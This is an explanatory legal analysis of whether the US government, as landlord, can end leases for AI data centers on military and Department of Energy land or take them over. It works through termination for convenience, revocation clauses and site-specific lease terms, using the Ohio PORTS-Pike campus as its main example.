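# Evicting or taking over AI data centers on federal land: termination for convenience, lease default and step-in rights

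## Who owns what at an AI data center on federal land

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. Since 2025, the US government has offered companies land for these centers on military bases and at Department of Energy (DOE) sites, several of which once produced material for nuclear weapons. The companies pay for construction, while the government keeps ownership of the land and collects rent in cash or services.

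At least one frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, has taken leases on a campus that lies partly on federal land. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took the 20-year leases in southern Ohio in August 2026. If the government owns the land under a developer's cluster (the linked chips, networking and storage that train or run a model), can it later evict the developer or run the cluster itself?

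Owning the land does not by itself entitle the government to evict the tenant or take over the data center. A tenant has the right to keep even the landlord out for the length of the lease, so the government needs a lease clause, a breach by the tenant or a statute that allows it to enter. Getting the land back would not make the government the owner of everything on the site. The building, the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it) can each have a different owner, and each owner may have pledged its part to a lender. A legal power to take one of these may not cover the others.

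### The government as landlord

Most of these projects use a ground lease. The landlord rents out land for a long term, and the tenant builds on it with its own money and owns the buildings until the lease ends. The buildings then usually pass to the landlord, unless the lease requires the tenant to clear the site and return the land to its earlier condition (the restoration obligation). The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the DOE in charge of nuclear weapons, sought a tenant under this kind of lease to finance, build, own, operate and eventually decommission a data center and its power supply at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The decommissioning requirement suggests that the agency expects to get back an empty site rather than a working data center.

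On military land, the usual instrument is the enhanced-use lease (EUL). Under section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code, the secretary of a military department may lease out land that the department keeps but does not currently need, and must get at least fair market value for it. The developer can pay in kind, for example by repairing buildings on the base or supplying it with electricity. An EUL for a data center is in substance a ground lease authorized by this statute, which also affects how the lease can end.

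The Department of Energy (DOE) has its own authority to lease property. For the Ohio site, DOE's *CX-270875* (2025), an environmental review record, cites the Hall Amendment, which covers property the department does not currently need at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. Congress capped the first term of a Hall Amendment lease at ten years, although DOE may grant an option to renew for longer. If the signed Ohio lease relies on the Hall Amendment, a 20-year tenancy in a building on the federal parcel depends on a renewal partway through.

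Leasing land to a data center does not make the government its customer. The government would be a customer under a compute contract, in which an agency buys computing time or services from the operator. Procurement rules normally let the agency stop work under such a contract even if nobody is at fault, and while the contract runs, the agency can insist on the service it ordered. A landlord has not ordered any service to insist on. In its request for proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Department of Energy (2025) specified that the lease would be only for the use of federal land. In a fact sheet on the Ohio campus, the Department of Energy (2026) suggested that the site could support advanced research and national defense, but described its own part as leasing out land.

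When the government ends a compute contract, the company stays in its building with one fewer customer. Ending the lease forces the company to leave, but does not give the government any computing time. An agency can be both landlord and customer of the same company, with separate rights under the lease and the compute contract.

### From the ground up to the model weights

The Ohio project, the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, shows how many parties can stand between the government and a running model. Part of it occupies the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War. The developer is SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

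The bottom layer is the land, which the government leases to the site developer under a head lease. According to the Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026), Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, which the department describes as an SB Energy affiliate, has leased about 189 acres, known as Batch 1, for an AI campus. Baxtel's *SB Energy*, an entry in a commercial directory of data centers, dates the lease to February 2026. The lease is phased, and the name "Batch 1" suggests that the department has further batches in mind.

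SB Energy will build, own and operate the buildings, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it joined the project, and OpenAI will use them for frontier training and for its products. Each building has a separate lease, and Baxtel lists 17 SB Energy subsidiaries that each signed one with an OpenAI affiliate. The leases are triple-net, meaning the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available. Because the leases are separate, the end of one does not by itself end the other 16, unless they contain clauses that treat a default under one as a default under all.

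A lease of a building on the federal parcel is a sublease. The subtenant's rights come from the head tenant's and as a rule cannot outlast them. So if the DOE validly ended the head lease, OpenAI would lose its right to that building even if it had paid every bill on time. The standard protection is a non-disturbance agreement, in which the head landlord promises to let the subtenant stay if the head lease ends. OpenAI's exposure on the federal parcel depends largely on whether it has such a promise from the DOE. There could also be another lease between the DOE's lease and OpenAI's, if the SB Energy subsidiary that signed OpenAI's lease is itself a tenant of the company that signed with the DOE.

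The power supply has other owners again, and the government may own some of it as well as the land. SB Energy has told investors that it does not expect to own or operate the gas-fired plants that are to power the campus, and that a SoftBank affiliate outside its own group is developing them. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* (2026) reports that the US government will own the 9.2-gigawatt gas plant. Japan is to provide the funding, which the DOE puts at $33.3 billion, under a trade and investment agreement with the United States.

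Owning that plant would give the government a way to pressure the tenant independently of any lease, since an AI campus is useless without electricity. But Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes a first plant of up to about 2 gigawatts that still needs state approval, with construction due to start in early 2027. The first 800 megawatts of the data center will run largely on the utility AEP Ohio's existing lines. The on-site substations and distribution equipment belong with the buildings. Pike County's term sheet with SB Energy (2026) counts them as part of the data center project and excludes the power plants.

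SB Energy hands over its buildings ready for racks, so the chips are a separate purchase. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is the exclusive supplier. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* mentions reported talks between Nvidia and OpenAI on financing chip purchases that could reach $350 billion over the life of the project. Depending on the outcome, OpenAI may own the chips or rent them from a financing company. Either way, the chips are movable equipment. A landlord who recovers a building does not ordinarily acquire the equipment that a tenant installed for its business, and the equipment's owner may remove it.

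The weights would be the hardest layer for the government to reach through property law. OpenAI can keep copies in several places, and it could delete the Ohio copy or move it over a network long before anyone could remove a rack. Title to a building, or even to a storage drive, does not include the right to use a company's trade secrets. Without the weights, the cluster would still be very valuable to an agency with its own models to run. The government would need only the land and buildings to stop OpenAI from using the site, but to operate OpenAI's models it would need the weights and probably also some of the people who know how to run them.

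Lenders have claims on several of these layers. The financing plan described in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* combines equity with project loans and possibly public bonds, and Nvidia guarantees part of the lease payments on the first nine buildings. A lender can take a mortgage on private land but not on federal land, where it becomes a leasehold mortgagee, secured by the tenant's lease and the buildings. That security has value only while the lease lasts, so lenders have a strong reason to oppose any clause that would let the government end it early. A lender that finances the chips would have a separate claim on them. Pike County's term sheet ties some of the county's payments to the closing of construction financing for particular buildings, so different buildings may well have different lenders.

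### Which buildings stand on federal land

The federal parcel is a small part of the campus. In a notice to the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates environmental reviews, SB Energy said the data center complex would be on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the DOE site. Batch 1 would be about 6.5 percent of the two areas together. Documents differ on the private acreage. Data Center Frontier found about 1,300 acres and only two buildings on the project's permitting dashboard, but 2,700 acres in the council's description of its wider portfolio.

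The best evidence on the buildings is the registration statement that SB Energy filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its planned stock-market listing. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley 2026), a report for the local J News Network, found two groups of buildings in the filing, nine with a combined capacity of 4,248 megawatts and eight with 3,776. SB Energy expects a substantial majority of them to stand outside DOE property. State permit applications that Salley reviewed show six of the buildings near Bobo Road, part of a development that has spread well beyond the old plant. Baxtel's directory entry assigns the 189 federal acres to the first data center building alone. The entry is weaker evidence than the securities filing, but the two are consistent. Together they put one building on federal land, or a few if later batches follow.

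Both groups average 472 megawatts per building. If the buildings are alike, the one on Batch 1 would hold about 6 percent of the full 8,024 megawatts. OpenAI expects only 800 megawatts in 2028, so if that building opens in that phase, it would account for more than half of the capacity running then.

The government is not the landlord for the rest of the campus. OpenAI's lease there comes from a private owner, with no head lease above it for the DOE to end. *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’* (Salley, 2026) describes a November 2026 letter, found in Ohio's environmental files, from the DOE to a sister company of the developer. The department's air monitors and six of its groundwater wells now stand on land that the developer has bought, and they can stay only with the developer's permission. If it refuses, the department will remove the equipment or abandon it in the ground.

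The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus latest to gain FAST-41 coverage* (2026) describes the campus as a DOE site combined with nearby private land, which is more accurate than Latitude Media's description of the whole campus as on federal land. There is no cluster to seize yet. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* notes that SB Energy has no operating data centers, and in October 2026 the company was still some weeks away from clearing the ground for the first phase. The county's commissioners approved the term sheet on November 18, but Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, notes that it is non-binding and that no definitive agreement exists.

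### The other sites

In July 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced four sites for AI data centers. A later DOE slide presentation lists them as Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Portsmouth was not among them but has since overtaken all four.

Paducah, another former enrichment plant, is the furthest along of the four. In its July press release, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the Department of Energy named the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the power company NextEra Energy to build and own its energy supply. Earlier in the year, the Department of Energy (2026) set out a plan to lease about 785 acres there, and its *CX-270955* (2026) covers another 188 acres. The July press release mentions no signed lease and no AI company as tenant.

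Also in July 2026, the department chose the contractor Amentum and the data center company DC Blox for a 1-gigawatt campus at Savannah River, according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. Bids for Idaho were due in November 2025. The department expected to announce its choice by December 19 of that year, according to Mondaq's *Department of Energy solicits proposals for AI data centers and co-located power*. Plans for Oak Ridge have stalled. In *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*, Pounds wrote in August 2026 that the department had asked for proposals but not accepted them, and had turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky.

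On military land, the investment firm Carlyle is the developer for Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center operator CyrusOne is the developer for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army offered land at nine more installations in November 2026. The Air Force had invited proposals for five of its bases a year earlier.

After a developer is chosen, the two sides still have to negotiate the lease, and the developer may still have to find a company to fill the building. The table gives the position in early December 2026, and "None confirmed" does not rule out a lease or tenancy that the parties have not made public.

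| Site | Developer | Lease from the government signed? | Frontier developer as tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (DOE) | SB Energy | Yes, about 189 acres | Yes, OpenAI |
| Paducah, Kentucky (DOE) | Brookfield; NextEra for power | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (DOE) | Amentum and DC Blox | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Idaho National Laboratory (DOE) | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
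| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (DOE) | None; proposals not accepted | No | No |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Nine further Army installations | None confirmed; on offer since November 2026 | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Air Force bases | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |

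Where the parties have not yet signed a lease, the government can still ask for any right to end the tenancy, or to enter and operate the building, that a developer and its lenders will accept. The Batch 1 lease is already signed, so the government would have to reopen it to get any further right, though a second batch at Portsmouth would give it another chance to ask.

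## Termination for convenience: ending a federal contract without fault

Federal agencies' standard purchasing contracts let them stop the work at any time, even if the contractor has done everything right, and pay only for the work done so far. Lawyers call this termination for convenience. If the government had the same power as a landlord, it could end a data center lease almost at will, and the tenant could not claim the profits it had expected to make.

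### From war contracts to a standard clause

After the Civil War, the Navy no longer needed machinery it had ordered, so it suspended the work and settled with the manufacturer for the part already done. In *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Company* (1875), the Supreme Court upheld the Navy secretary's authority to do this, reasoning that the public service would suffer if department heads could not suspend contracts and settle them. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* (2015) treats the case as the origin of an inherent government right to terminate. But *Corliss* concerned a settlement that both sides had accepted, so it is weaker support for imposing one on an unwilling contractor.

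During the First World War, Congress authorized the president to cancel contracts. In *Russell Motor Car* (1923), the Supreme Court held that this right was an implied term of the contracts the statute covered. In *College Point Boat* (1925), it allowed the government to rely on the right even after the government had broken the contract. An opinion in *Klein v. United States* (1961) notes that a special statute in force at the time permitted the cancellation in *College Point Boat*.

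Termination clauses became routine in the Second World War, and agencies kept using them in peacetime. The clauses had begun as a way to avoid buying more than the war effort needed, but contracting officers came to use them far more broadly (Holland & Knight, 2010). Since 1984 the standard clauses have been in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most purchases by executive agencies.

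The Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the whole FAR in April 2025. According to Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations*, the council that maintains the FAR released a new version of Part 49, which covers terminations, that August. Agencies adopt the new text through "deviations", which let them depart from the official FAR until formal rulemaking is complete. The Department of Energy, the landlord in Ohio, posted its copy in September as *RFO Parts 49 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025).

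The rewrite did not make contracts easier to end. GSA, the agency that manages much of the government's property and purchasing, described the new Part 49 as an update for clarity and usability. The text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, supports that description because it keeps the power to terminate, the limit on payment and the rule against paying profit on unperformed work.

A rule proposed in June 2026 would cut the time a contractor has to submit its claim for payment from a year to 90 days, with any request for more time due within 60 days. It would also make audits of large claims optional. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) warns that a contractor who misses the deadline without asking for an extension loses the right to appeal the amount. The new deadline could be hard to meet for a contractor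 with many suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) points out that the contractor would have to resolve its subcontractors' claims within the same 90 days. In late September, the law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that the council had begun eight of 12 planned rulemakings and had given no date for the final rules.

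### Notice, stopping work and payment

The contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and end the contract, starts the process by sending the contractor a written notice. The notice identifies the clause that authorizes the termination, the effective date and how much of the contract is ending. The officer must send copies at the same time to any known guarantor, surety or assignee, such as a bank that has taken over the contractor's right to payment. The contractor gets no period to correct problems, because it has done nothing wrong.

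The contracting officer only has to decide that ending the contract is in the government's interest. The Congressional Research Service lists reasons that courts and boards of contract appeals have accepted, including a breakdown in the relationship, a wish to do the work in-house and the contractor's refusal to accept a contract change. An agency could therefore ask an AI company for new terms and end the contract if the company refused.

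The contractor must then stop work and cancel the related subcontracts. Under the standard clause for fixed-price contracts, *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)*, the officer can demand title to completed work and to materials the contractor produced or acquired for the job. If the contractor was building a cluster for the agency to own, the agency could obtain the unfinished cluster this way. If the agency was buying only computing time, the chips are the contractor's own equipment, which the agency was never going to receive, so the clause is a poor basis for taking them.

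Next, the contractor submits a settlement proposal listing its costs and the profit it claims on them. If the two sides cannot agree on a figure, the officer gives the contractor at least 15 days to submit evidence and then decides the amount. The contractor can appeal that decision. The government may make partial payments before the amount is settled, and the contract stays terminated even if the contractor disputes the amount.

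For a fixed-price contract that the government ends completely, the basic formula is:

**Amount due = costs incurred + reasonable profit on those costs + settlement expenses − payments already made**

Not counting settlement expenses, total payments to the contractor cannot exceed the contract price. Settlement expenses are the costs of winding up, such as accounting, legal and storage fees.

Suppose an agency has agreed to pay $600 million for computing and ends the contract when the contractor has spent $320 million and received $200 million. Profit on the costs at 8 percent is $25.6 million, so the allowance for the work is $345.6 million, well under the $600 million cap. The agency adds $5 million in settlement expenses, subtracts the $200 million it has already paid, and owes the contractor $150.6 million.

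The contractor receives no profit on work it did not perform. If it had expected to earn 8 percent on its costs throughout, its profit on the full contract would have been about $44.4 million. It loses about $18.8 million of that.

A contractor that was going to lose money receives much less. It gets no profit, and the officer multiplies its costs by the ratio of the contract price to what the whole job would have cost. If the whole job would have cost $750 million, the ratio is 0.8, so the $320 million in costs counts as $256 million and the final payment falls to $61 million.

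The $320 million is also subject to the government's cost rules, which generally exclude equipment and supplies that the contractor can use for other customers. Most AI chips fall into this category. If the contractor spent much of the money on chips it can switch to other work, the government will argue that it should pay only for their use up to the termination.

A contract for computing time might well follow a different rule, because companies sell such services on the open market and the FAR treats commercial services separately. Under *12.403 Termination*, the contractor receives a share of the contract price equal to the share of the work it has done, plus any charges it can show resulted directly from the termination. The termination does not give the government a right to audit the contractor's records. If the company had delivered 45 percent of the service and could show $5 million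 in charges, it would get another $75 million.

| $ million | Profitable fixed-price contract | Loss-making fixed-price contract | Commercial service, 45% performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for work | 345.6 | 256 | 270 |
| Settlement expenses or termination charges | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Payments already made | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| **Amount due** | **150.6** | **61** | **75** |

The commercial rule can be hard on a data center operator, which spends heavily on equipment before it delivers any computing. The operator could try to claim some of that spending as a charge resulting from the termination, but would have to show the connection.

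Some contracts cost even less to leave. If an agency has promised to buy only a minimum amount, it can order that amount and stop. If it has an option to extend a contract for another year, it can let the option lapse. The Congressional Research Service notes that a contractor normally recovers nothing for orders or option years that the agency never committed to.

### What stops an agency from abusing the power

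A contractor that wants more than the formula allows has to prove that the termination itself was a breach. A 1982 case looked as if it might make this easier. The Navy had promised to buy all the pest control it needed at certain housing from one company, then gave the work to a cheaper bidder whose price it had known all along. When the company sued, the Navy argued that the court should treat its conduct as a termination for convenience, although it had never sent a notice.

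The Court of Claims rejected that defense in *Torncello v. United States* (1982). The court reasoned that if the government could drop a contract whenever it liked, its promise would be worth nothing and there would be no real contract. The lead opinion would have allowed termination only if circumstances had changed since the contract was signed.

The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in these cases, rejected that broader test in Krygoski Construction v. United States (1996). The Army had hired a company to demolish buildings at an old military site in Michigan, but ended the contract to seek new bids after the company found far more asbestos than expected. The trial court, drawing on Torncello, awarded the company $1,456,851.20 in damages, including lost profits. The Federal Circuit reversed, confining Torncello to cases in which the government signs a contract without intending to keep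 it. In other cases, the contractor must show bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion.

Bad faith is very hard to prove. Courts presume that officials act honestly, and have long required "well-nigh irrefragable proof" to show otherwise, a phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service. In Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States (2002), the Federal Circuit explained that this means clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. A company would typically need evidence that officials meant to harm it, and suspicious timing alone would rarely be enough. Contractors have had more success when an agency tried to terminate a contract that had already expired, since the right to terminate expires with the contract.

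Agencies used the power on a large scale in 2025. In October 2025, the website of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, listed about 13,400 terminated contracts and claimed savings of about $61 billion. The savings claim is unreliable because DOGE often counted the most an agency could have spent under a contract rather than what it was likely to spend. Politico examined $32.7 billion of the claimed savings in August 2025 and found that the real figure was closer to $1.4 billion. The number of contracts is better evidence of how readily agencies end them, although the list does not separate terminations for convenience from other terminations.

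DOGE also listed more than 200 terminated leases. These are not a precedent for evicting a company from government land, because the government was the tenant and was giving up space it rented from private owners.

### Whether the power covers a lease of government land

Part 2 of the FAR defines an acquisition as obtaining supplies or services by contract, with money Congress has appropriated, for the government's own use. Its definition of supplies excludes land and interests in land. A ground lease for a commercial data center does not fit the definition of an acquisition because the government is renting out land instead of buying something, it receives rent instead of spending appropriated money, and the tenant will use the site.

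In *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, federal contract specialists Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) also distinguish enhanced-use leases from contracts in which an agency is a data center's customer, and they apply the FAR to the customer contracts. In its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, the Department of the Air Force takes a similar approach for the five bases where it has offered land. The Department expects mainly commercial use, does not guarantee that it will buy anything, and would negotiate any purchase separately from the lease.

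A Federal Circuit case supports them. In Resource Conservation Group v. United States (2010), the Navy offered a former dairy farm for lease, and a company whose proposal it rejected sued under the law on procurement protests. The court held that leasing out government property is not procurement, because the government is not acquiring anything. The case was about awarding a lease, not ending one, but it would be odd for procurement law to apply only when the government wants to end the lease.

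The government can sometimes rely on a termination clause that its contract omits, because courts may read the clause in. In G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States (1963), a company had contracted to build Army housing at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The Army closed the base and canceled the project. The contract had no termination clause, so the company claimed the profits it would have earned. The Court of Claims read the standard clause into the contract because procurement regulations required it and it reflected a "deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy". This became known as the Christian doctrine.

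The Federal Circuit restated the test in K-Con v. Secretary of the Army (2018). A court can add a clause to a contract if the regulations make it mandatory for that kind of contract and it also expresses an important procurement policy. A lease of government land fails the first condition, because the FAR does not require such leases to include a termination clause.

A government lawyer could avoid this problem by relying on Corliss instead. If the right to terminate is inherent in the government's power to make contracts, it does not depend on the FAR. In Aerolease Long Beach v. United States (1994), which the Congressional Research Service cites, a court went beyond ordinary procurement and read a termination clause into a lease of real property, and the Federal Circuit affirmed. The lawyer could add that a data center tenant often pays partly in services. The Air Force, for example, requires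 first refusal on the power from any dedicated plant during a grid outage, which looks rather like buying backup electricity. Under the housing program in Christian, the government was normally a landlord too, since builders leased the site from it.

This is the best case for the government, but I do not think it succeeds.

In Corliss the Navy was buying machinery, and in Christian the Army was buying homes. Aerolease appears to have involved the usual kind of federal lease, in which the government rents space from a private owner and so is also the buyer. The doctrine exists so that the public does not have to keep paying for things it no longer needs, but when the government is the landlord, it is not paying for anything. If a court treated rent paid in services as a purchase, it could let the agency stop taking the services without giving it back the land.

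The payment formula is also hard to apply to a ground lease. It reimburses the cost of work up to a price that the government agreed to pay, but under a ground lease the government has not ordered any work and the tenant pays the government. If a court took the government's price to be zero, a tenant that had spent billions of dollars on a building would recover only its settlement expenses, which would fall well short of the fair compensation that Part 49 calls for. To avoid this, the court would have to invent a new formula.

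The Supreme Court has also applied general contract law to leases the government grants. In Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States (2000), it held that the government had broken its contracts with companies that held offshore oil leases. The leasing statute for military land has its own provision on revocation, which would be unnecessary if every government lease already contained an unwritten right to terminate.

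The government very probably cannot terminate a data center lease for convenience unless the lease says so. Covering the land and the computing service in one document would not necessarily change this, because the standard clause lets the government end "performance of work" and does not mention a tenant's right to occupy land. An agency that wanted to be able to end the lease and the service together would need to write that into the agreement.

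### Ending the compute contract while the lease continues

A developer that loses only its compute contract still owes rent, but it can sell the freed capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. When computing power is scarce, the developer may find another customer quickly.

For a frontier developer, the lost revenue could also be minor. The whole $600 million contract in the example is less than 0.2 percent of the $350 billion that chips for the Ohio campus could cost. Termination would do more harm to a smaller operator that had borrowed against its government contract. Its lender might treat the loss of the contract as a default on the loan, and if the operator then stopped paying rent, the government could have grounds to act under the lease.

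## Revocation clauses in federal land leases

A lease can give the government a right of termination that procurement law does not. A revocation clause lets the landlord end the lease even if the tenant has not breached it. Congress requires this clause in every lease of military land unless the secretary of the military department decides to omit it. Congress left the matter to negotiation for Department of Energy land, so the department can revoke a lease only if it negotiated for that right.

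### Military land

Section 2667 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Leases*, which authorizes enhanced-use leases on Army and Air Force bases, limits a lease to five years unless the secretary determines that a longer one will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Under the current text, a lease also "shall permit the Secretary to revoke the lease at any time" unless the secretary determines that omitting the provision will serve one of those two ends.

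The secretary makes separate decisions about how long a lease lasts and whether it can be revoked. The Army can lawfully grant a 50-year lease that it may revoke the following month, so a long lease does not necessarily make the tenant secure.

Section 2667 sets no notice period for revoking a lease "at any time" and does not list acceptable reasons. Congress did anticipate that the government might revoke a lease to sell the land, and it let the secretary give the tenant the first right to buy in that case. At a data center on an active base, military need is a more likely reason. The section covers only land that the department does not need for the time being, a condition that Congress dropped in 2000 and restored in 2008, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. That condition limits which land the secretary can lease out. If the Army later wants the land for a training range,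 the lease does not end automatically, and the Army has to use its revocation clause.

A developer might accept a narrower clause, such as one allowing revocation on two years' notice or only in wartime. Such a clause does not let the secretary revoke "at any time", so it does not satisfy the default rule. It is safer for both sides if the secretary first determines that the full clause should be left out, then adds the narrower one under the general power to set lease terms.

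The 1947 act from which section 2667 descends let the government revoke any lease during a national emergency declared by the president, even if the secretary had left out the ordinary revocation clause. Congress removed that rule in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and section 2667's current lease conditions do not replace it. If the secretary leaves out the clause now, a presidential declaration does not restore the right to revoke, so the government would need an emergency term in the lease or a separate emergency statute.

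A tenant is in a weaker position if its lease has no revocation clause and nobody can show that the secretary decided to omit it. The government could ask a court to read the clause into the lease under the *Christian* doctrine. That doctrine fits revocation much better than it fits termination for convenience, because section 2667 requires a revocation clause by default.

The tenant could make two arguments in response. First, courts developed the doctrine for purchases, so the government would have to persuade a judge to extend it to a lease. Second, the statute does not require a written determination, so a secretary who signs a lease without the clause has arguably decided to omit it. The second argument is reasonable because courts usually presume that officials did what the law required, but a tenant about to spend billions of dollars would be safer with a signed determination attached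 to the lease.

Section 2667 does not require the government to pay anything when it revokes a lease, and it bars leases that commit the department to annual payments of more than $500,000. Congress introduced this limit in 2008 for leasebacks, in which the department rents property back from its own tenant, and extended it to other annual payments in 2011. A single payment on revocation may fall outside the limit, but a payout spread over several years looks much more like an annual payment. The limit also prevents the Army from using the lease to rent back a large cluster, so it would have to buy the computing under a separate contract.

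### Department of Energy land

The Department of Energy works under looser statutes. Section 161(g) of the Atomic Energy Act lets it sell, lease, grant and dispose of property. Doran and colleagues explain that this power covers land the government originally acquired for atomic energy purposes. The department relied on the Act at Oak Ridge.

For Ohio, it cited the Hall Amendment, in section 7256 of title 42. That provision caps a lease's first term at ten years and largely leaves the other conditions to the secretary. Another property statute, section 1304(b) of title 40, covers transfers to state and local governments for widening roads, so it could not support a data center lease.

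None of these statutes requires or forbids a revocation clause. If a DOE lease has no such clause, a tenant that meets its obligations can expect to stay until the term ends.

Neither these statutes nor section 2667 sets what the government owes when it revokes a lease. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act does set compensation for offshore oil and gas leases. When the Interior Department cancels one under the Act, the company generally receives either the fair value of the rights it has lost or what it has spent on the lease minus what it has earned from it, with interest, whichever is less. If the rights are worth $900 million and the company has $400 million in unrecovered spending, it gets $400 million.

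If the government revokes a data center's lease, the tenant gets whatever compensation the revocation clause provides. If the clause provides none, the tenant would have to argue that the government had taken its property, which is difficult when the government could revoke the lease from the day it was signed.

### The terms on offer

The Oak Ridge solicitation is the most detailed public account of what the Department of Energy wants from a tenant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) reserves a right to end the lease under conditions that the lease would define. The department attached a draft ground lease for one of the two sites. A procurement website's summary of the files, under the heading U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals*, lists a national emergency and a change in the mission of Oak Ridge National Laboratory as two of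 the draft's grounds for ending the lease. The summary mentions no notice period or payment.

If the lease allowed revocation during any declared national emergency, the department might be able to end it on the first day. Presidents have kept dozens of national emergencies in force at once, most of them concerning sanctions on foreign countries, and President Trump declared one over energy supply in January 2025. A tenant would want the clause to require an emergency that creates a specific need for the site.

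The department has much control over the other ground because it helps set the laboratory's mission. The solicitation describes that mission as discovery science supporting national priorities, including energy security, environmental sustainability and national security. This description is broad enough to help either side. The department could announce new priorities, but the tenant could reply that almost any new project falls within the old mission.

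The solicitation also includes a clause on foreign influence that the department may require, depending on the final negotiations. The tenant would have to give advance notice of certain events connected with a "foreign country of concern", including new debts to entities there, changes in the ownership of project partners, and the use of internet-connected equipment from such a country. If the department's review found a significant risk that the parties could not sufficiently reduce, the department could terminate the lease. The tenant could not appeal the review decision.

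At one of the two sites, the department could also sign a conditional lease before finishing its environmental review. If it then decided against the project, the lease would end. This right matters less once construction is under way.

Leaving would be expensive for the tenant. Whether the lease ended early or on time, the tenant would have to restore the site and demolish whatever the department told it to remove. Restoration includes ecological monitoring that typically lasts more than five years. The department could instead keep some or all of the buildings without paying for them.

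Together, these terms come close to a right to take over a data center. The department could end the lease under one clause and keep the building under another, without paying for it. However, it could keep only "structures or improvements", which would probably include built-in cooling and electrical systems but not the chips or the model weights. The department's choice is also "subject to applicable law", so the tenant might still be able to claim compensation.

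No tenant has accepted these terms. At one point the U.S. Department of Energy paused all its AI and energy land solicitations for a department-wide review, and by August 2026 it had rejected the Oak Ridge proposals. The draft is good evidence of the department's opening position, but the Ohio lease may be quite different.

The U.S. Army left bidders less room to bargain. Its notice *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers* (2026) offered 50-year leases at four installations and included a sample lease and a Business Terms Agreement. Companies accepted both documents by submitting a proposal, and the substantive terms were "not subject to further negotiation". The Army also reserved the right to resolve any conflict between the documents at its sole discretion.

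The notice does not reproduce the revocation terms of either document, so the triggers, notice period and payment remain unconfirmed. Under the statute, the lease must let the secretary revoke it at any time unless the secretary determined that it should not.

The Army may be more flexible than its notice suggests. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* describes the deals for Fort Bliss and Dugway as conditional, with work on the leases still to come. Its *RFP for Enhanced Use Lease (“EUL”) Opportunity Commercial Power Generation*, a notice for power plants at seven other installations, offers the same 50-year term but omits the warning against negotiation.

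Defense Daily reported that the Air Force told bidders for its five bases that a lease could run for 50 years, or longer if that would promote the national defense or the public interest. In April 2026 the Air Force offered another 4,700 acres at three installations in Alaska, according to CoStar News' *Pentagon's real estate mission leasing land for data centers*. The same statutory default applies to these leases, but it is unclear whether the Air Force intends to keep the revocation clause.

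In the table, "not established" does not mean that a lease lacks the term.

| Document | Grounds for ending the lease without fault | Notice | Payment to the tenant | Negotiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE solicitation for Oak Ridge | Conditions to be defined in the lease; foreign influence; decision against the project after environmental review | Not stated | None for buildings DOE keeps | Partly |
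| DOE draft ground lease for Oak Ridge | National emergency; change in the laboratory's mission | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Army sample lease and Business Terms Agreement | Not established | Not established | Not established | No, according to the notice |
| Air Force data center leases | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| DOE lease for Batch 1 in Ohio | Not established | Not established | Not established | Already signed |

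### Borrowing against a lease that can end early

A developer on leased land usually repays its construction loan from years of rent. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the companies at Fort Bliss and Dugway are each expected to invest billions of dollars. A lender to a project of that size will want to know what happens if the government revokes the lease before the developer repays the loan.

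Suppose a developer borrows $5 billion for 20 years at 6 percent and repays it in equal annual installments of about $436 million. After five years it still owes about $4.2 billion. If the government then revoked the lease without compensation, the lender would lose its claim on the building, and the developer would have to pay for demolition just as its income stopped.

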